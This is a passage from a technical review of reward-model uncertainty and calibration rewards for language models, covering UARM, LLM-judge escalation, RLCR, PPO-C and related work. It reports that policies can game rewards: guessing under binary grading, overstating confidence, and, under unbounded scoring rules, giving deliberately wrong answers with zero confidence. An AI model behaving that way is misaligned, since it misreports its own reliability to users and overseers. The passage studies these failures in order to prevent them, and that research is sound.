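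| Dataset | $R^2$, random half | $R^2$, best competitor | $R^2$, UARM | Squared error, random half | Squared error, UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 | 0.611 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 | 1.481 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.173 | 0.013 |

UARM did best on all three datasets, but its lead in $R^2$ over the best competitor was only 0.016 to 0.030. Part of the fall in squared error comes from choosing easier cases. On UltraFeedback, the reported figures imply that ratings in the half UARM selected varied only a little over 50% as much as those in the random half. The guarantee is about how often the intervals contain the actual rating, which the table doesn't show.

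Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves the trained policy, but they report results only for predictions on fixed datasets and leave broader tests of policy training to future work. The modified GRPO formula is therefore a plausible proposal without published evidence that it works.

### Does the guarantee survive training?

The coverage guarantee applies to responses that are exchangeable with the held-out ones. Training is meant to shift the policy towards high-scoring responses, which breaks this condition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make the intervals unreliable. Their comparison includes two conformal methods designed for changing data, but its test and training responses come from the same datasets, so it doesn't show which method would work best under such a shift.

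Selecting responses by score breaks the intervals' coverage guarantee even before the policy changes. Suppose a policy samples 16 equally good responses whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors, and the interval around each score contains the true reward 90% of the time. The interval for the highest-scoring response contains the true reward only if all 16 errors are below 1.645 standard deviations, which has a probability of $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. The guarantee still holds for a response picked at random, but best-of-N and training both favour high scores.

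A developer could restore the 90% guarantee for random samples by collecting new ratings for the current policy's responses and choosing the interval width again. The developer would have to do this repeatedly, because each round of training changes the responses. Without new ratings, the guarantee doesn't hold, but the intervals may still be wider for strange responses than for ordinary ones, which is enough for a rough penalty.

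### Alternatives to a penalty

A developer who knows that a reward is uncertain has options besides lowering it. Suppose a policy samples four responses. One scores 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the others score 2, 1 and 0 with no uncertainty. The table shows how each option changes the uncertain response's position relative to the group's mean.

| Treatment | Reward used | Difference from the group's mean |
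|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +3 |
| Variance rule with $\beta = 1$ | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Discard the response | None | No update |
| Ask a judge or person, who finds a true reward of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ask a judge or person, who finds a true reward of 6 | 6 | +3.75 |

The variance rule makes the policy less likely to produce the response, even if it is excellent. Discarding the response avoids that mistake, but the policy then learns nothing from it. Getting a second opinion is the only option whose result depends on the response's actual quality, but it takes the most resources.

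The measured benefits of discarding responses with uncertain rewards are in prediction. UARM made smaller errors on the less uncertain half of each dataset, and Lou and colleagues found a similar gain in URM's rankings. Neither result shows that training on the remaining responses produces a better policy, and filtering by uncertainty can't remove responses that the reward model confidently overrates.

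Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a reward model that compares two responses directly. Any constant added to both scores for a prompt cancels in the comparison, so disagreement about that constant can't be mistaken for uncertainty about which response is better. The model divides its predicted margin by a factor $u$, which is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. A margin of 2 gives the favored response a 0.88 probability of being better when $u$ is 1, and 0.73 when $u$ is 2. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, an LLM judge compares the pair instead.

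The system doesn't use the size of the margin to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge, because that judge might supply missing knowledge but can't settle an even split between annotators. Training the policy requires each response's average margin over the others in its group, so a group of eight requires 28 comparisons. Sending every pair to a judge that reasons at length would be slow, whereas the reward model can handle the familiar pairs quickly.

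A strong judge can be much more accurate than a conventional reward model on difficult pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where responses differ subtly in content and misleadingly in style, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong conventional reward model, was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues also compared sending the judge pairs chosen by uncertainty with sending it the same number of random pairs. Choosing by uncertainty gave higher accuracy on reward-model benchmarks and better results after policy training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between uncertainty and error, because it tests whether uncertainty helps decide which pairs to send to the judge.

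The judge outputs only which response is better or that the two are tied, and the system treats any preference as highly confident. A wrong preference therefore gets nearly full weight in training, and even DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on about a fifth of the hard pairs. If the judge gave a calibrated probability instead, its errors would affect training less.

Researchers can also use a reward model's uncertainty to choose the responses for which human labels would be most useful. In the clearest measured result so far, Gleave and Irving found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. *RewardUQ* cites later methods that use uncertainty to choose what to label, and more varied ensembles might do better.

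Reward models in an ensemble can share errors, which is a reason to label some randomly chosen responses even if selection by disagreement improves. If half of a policy's responses are now lists, a random sample of 20 will include about ten lists, and annotators can show whether people really like the format. Selection by disagreement could miss the problem entirely, because the models' scores for lists agree.

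*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that an AI judge must recognise when to ask for guidance, because it will often be weaker and cheaper to run than the system it oversees. It recommends calibrating the judge's uncertainty against the most reliable oversight available. A reward model calibrated to ordinary annotators would not meet this standard. If 90% of annotators miss a subtle error in a proof, the model can correctly predict their preference with 90% confidence and never send the proof to an expert.

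## How rewards shape the confidence a model states

The sections so far cover confidence in the reward signal, but a policy can also state confidence in its own answers, for example by ending a response with "Confidence: 70%". A well-calibrated reward doesn't guarantee that this stated confidence is well calibrated. A verifier that never makes a mistake is perfectly calibrated, but a policy trained on its verdicts may still state 100% confidence in every answer, because the verdicts don't depend on the confidence the policy states.

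### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If a policy has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours the guess. The guess earns the same average reward whether the policy states 10% or 100% confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, and finds that the vast majority of popular benchmarks use it.

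One remedy is to penalise wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. Answering then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being correct, $p$, is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer earns $-3$, so the 10% guess has an expected reward of $-2.6$.

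Another remedy is to reward abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 55% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. A policy that always abstained would earn the maximum under this rule alone, so the reward doesn't explain why the model kept answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that its size controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. An abstention shows only that the chance of success is below some threshold.

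### Reward models that prefer confident responses

A correct-or-not reward does not depend on stated confidence, but a preference-trained reward model can give higher rewards to responses that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using about 3,000 response pairs from the original RewardBench. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then attached random confidence scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The table shows how often two reward models gave the higher reward to the option named in the first column.

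| Option | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The better response, with no confidence attached to either | 92% | 75% |
| High confidence, on two copies of the better response | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence, on two copies of the worse response | 87% | 59% |
| The better response with low confidence, against the worse with high | 41% | 64% |

The third row is the most worrying, because low confidence would be more appropriate for a bad response. Attaching misleading numbers cut ArmoRM's accuracy from 92% to 41%.

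Leng and colleagues propose two changes to training with PPO. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on preference pairs with high and low confidence attached to each response. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+_{\text{high}})-r(y^+_{\text{low}})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y^-_{\text{low}})-r(y^-_{\text{high}})\big),$$

which favours high confidence on the preferred response $y^+$ and low confidence on the rejected one $y^-$. For one reward model, this cut the preference for high confidence on rejected responses from 94% to 38%. It also cut the preference for high confidence on good responses, from 97% to 64%.

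The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining response as $\hat r$, and adjusts this score using the stated confidence $s$ and a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

With $\Delta = 1$, a response that scores 3 earns 4.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 at a confidence of 0.1. A response that scores −1 earns −2.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 at a confidence of 0.1.

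This formula rewards exaggeration because it is linear in $s$, so the confidence that maximizes reward is always 0 or 1, as with absolute error. It also compares scores across prompts, although a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. If mathematics answers score around 5, poems score around 1 and the running average is 3, nearly every mathematics answer gets a higher reward for stating high confidence, even if it is wrong.

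The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets, for Llama3-8B when it reasoned before answering.

| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.44 (55%) | 0.19 (71%) | 0.44 (42%) |
| PPO | 0.26 (74%) | 0.18 (74%) | 0.47 (41%) |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.26 (74%) | 0.27 (72%) | 0.55 (41%) |
| PPO-M | 0.19 (77%) | 0.16 (73%) | 0.43 (44%) |
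| PPO-C | 0.15 (76%) | 0.12 (72%) | 0.33 (47%) |

The third row is the most direct test of whether biased reward models cause overconfidence, because the original reward model could reward the policy's stated confidence. Calibration became clearly worse on two of the three datasets. Both new methods lowered ECE and roughly preserved accuracy. On GSM8K, however, up to half of PPO-M's improvement over PPO could come from its higher accuracy. The AUROC of stated confidence on that dataset was only 0.55 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C, so stated confidence was still a poor way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

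### A reward for both accuracy and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper accepted at the conference ICLR 2026, add a Brier term to the correctness reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

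$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. For an answer with success chance $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The best stated confidence is therefore $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The 10% guess now earns 0.01 on average if the policy states a confidence of 0.1, but −0.63 if it states 0.9. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so guessing still earns slightly more, as long as the stated confidence matches the guess's chance of being right.

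Under RLCR, the incentive to improve depends on the difficulty of the question. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a plain correctness reward, either change adds 0.10, so RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on questions the policy usually gets wrong.

### Why the scoring rule needs a limit

If the reward consists only of the Brier term, a model can get the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. The correctness reward has to be large enough to prevent this.

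No finite correctness reward is large enough for the logarithmic rule. With a correctness reward of 1, a policy that states $q = p$ earns

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

on average. This is −0.31 at $p = 0.3$ and stays below zero until $p$ reaches about 0.65. Below that point, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt. A larger correctness reward lowers the threshold but never removes it, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. If we doubled the Brier term, deliberate errors would pay whenever $p$ was below 0.5.

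Tan and colleagues give a simple test of whether a reward that already makes honest confidence optimal also favors accuracy. At a confidence close to zero, a correct answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. Some rewards with unlimited penalties pass this test. One of theirs gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q+\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, but the reward still favors accuracy. A bounded scoring rule is therefore sufficient but not necessary for rewarding both accuracy and honest confidence.

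Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic rule on an artificial task in which the policy predicts which of five options a random process will produce next. The policy learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34% under the Brier rule. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy there was 59.5% under the logarithmic rule and 62.1% under the Brier rule. Tan and colleagues report that models can learn to give deliberately wrong answers to some questions in practical datasets when the reward fails their test.

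### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule without a correctness reward. The policy receives a reward of $\log q$ if its answer is correct and $\log(1-q)$ if it is wrong, where $q$ is its stated confidence. To keep the policy from learning to give wrong answers deliberately, the method generates the answer first, holds it fixed and trains only the confidence statement.

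The policy states confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the method limits $q$ to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Moving from 9 to 10 then adds 0.10 to the reward for a correct answer and subtracts 4.61 for a wrong one, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above about 98%. The threshold under the Brier rule is 95%, so the logarithmic rule discourages claims of certainty more strongly.

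Training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on the trivia questions in TriviaQA lowered its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Among unfamiliar tasks, its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but barely changed on CommonsenseQA, going from 0.28 to 0.29.

The researchers also retested PPO-M and PPO-C on TriviaQA. Their ECEs were 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the untrained model's 0.35. The improvements Leng and colleagues found may therefore depend on the model or the task.

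### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and, separately, on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with a plain correctness reward and with a separate classifier that estimates whether the plain model's answers are correct. Each cell gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets. The unfamiliar tasks are six other datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

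| Method | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar tasks, after HotpotQA | Mathematics | Unfamiliar tasks, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 (39.7%) | 0.40 (53.3%) | 0.39 (56.1%) | 0.45 (47.8%) |
| Correctness reward | 0.37 (63.0%) | 0.46 (53.9%) | 0.26 (72.9%) | 0.49 (52.5%) |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 0.07 (63.0%) | 0.24 (53.9%) | 0.10 (72.9%) | 0.33 (52.5%) |
| RLCR | 0.03 (62.1%) | 0.21 (56.2%) | 0.10 (72.7%) | 0.25 (50.9%) |

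With the plain correctness reward, ECE and accuracy add up to about 100% in every column, as they would if the model claimed to be certain of nearly every answer. RLCR reduced this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy, but its ECE was still seven times as high on unfamiliar tasks as on HotpotQA. Stated confidence therefore also loses calibration when the domain changes.

In mathematics, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR had the higher AUROC after both kinds of training.

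RLCR also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty, which could explain part of the gain. Adding this analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from RLCR raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining left ECE at 0.31, probably because it trains the model only to judge whether its chance of success is above one threshold.

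### Replications and criticism in 2026

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated RLCR with Qwen3-8B on mathematics in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH500, while its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had mostly shifted its stated confidence between a few high values, which brought the average closer to its accuracy without showing which answers were doubtful.

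They trace this to the confidence values the model tended to state before training. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and reinforcement learning can reward only the values a policy samples. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the policy states 0.9 in 98% of samples and 0.3 in the other 2%. The update towards 0.3 is then about 13 times weaker than if the policy stated each value half the time.

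Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. Each target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of its answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, the target is 0.65 for a correct answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. They report better calibration and discrimination across five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy.

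In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found the same obstacle in token probabilities. Before training, at least 94% of the answers they sampled from each of three Qwen3 models had a probability above 0.99. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy but left these probabilities close to 1. This suggests that a correctness reward can preserve overconfidence that a model had before training.

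*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the update that improves accuracy partly opposes the one that improves calibration. This is consistent with the derivation for RLCR, which identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### When the correctness label is wrong

These rewards teach a policy to predict the verifier's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If the verifier passes a share $\rho_0$ of wrong answers and fails a share $\rho_1$ of correct ones, the best stated confidence under RLCR is

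$$q = \rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,p.$$

Suppose the verifier is perfect in mathematics, but in law it passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the policy learns to state 20% confidence in mathematics and 42% in law. Both confidence levels would appear perfectly calibrated in an evaluation that used the same verifier.

The labels in these experiments contain errors of this kind. For TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer (F1 score) is above 0.5. "Queen Elizabeth I" would pass when the reference is "Queen Elizabeth II", because two of the three words match. Damani and colleagues found that verifier errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. A program can check these almost perfectly, which is possible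 in few other domains.

The correction for known error rates, described earlier for verifiers, should also work here. Since $c$ is either 0 or 1, RLCR's reward simplifies to $2qc-q^2$, which is linear in $c$. Replacing $c$ with the corrected verdict therefore makes $p$ the best stated confidence again. But the developer needs separate error rates for each domain. If mathematics and law had the same number of correct answers and the same number of wrong answers, the pooled rates would be 15% and 5%. For answers with a 20% chance of being right, a policy trained with these pooled rates would learn to state about 6% confidence in mathematics and 34% in law.
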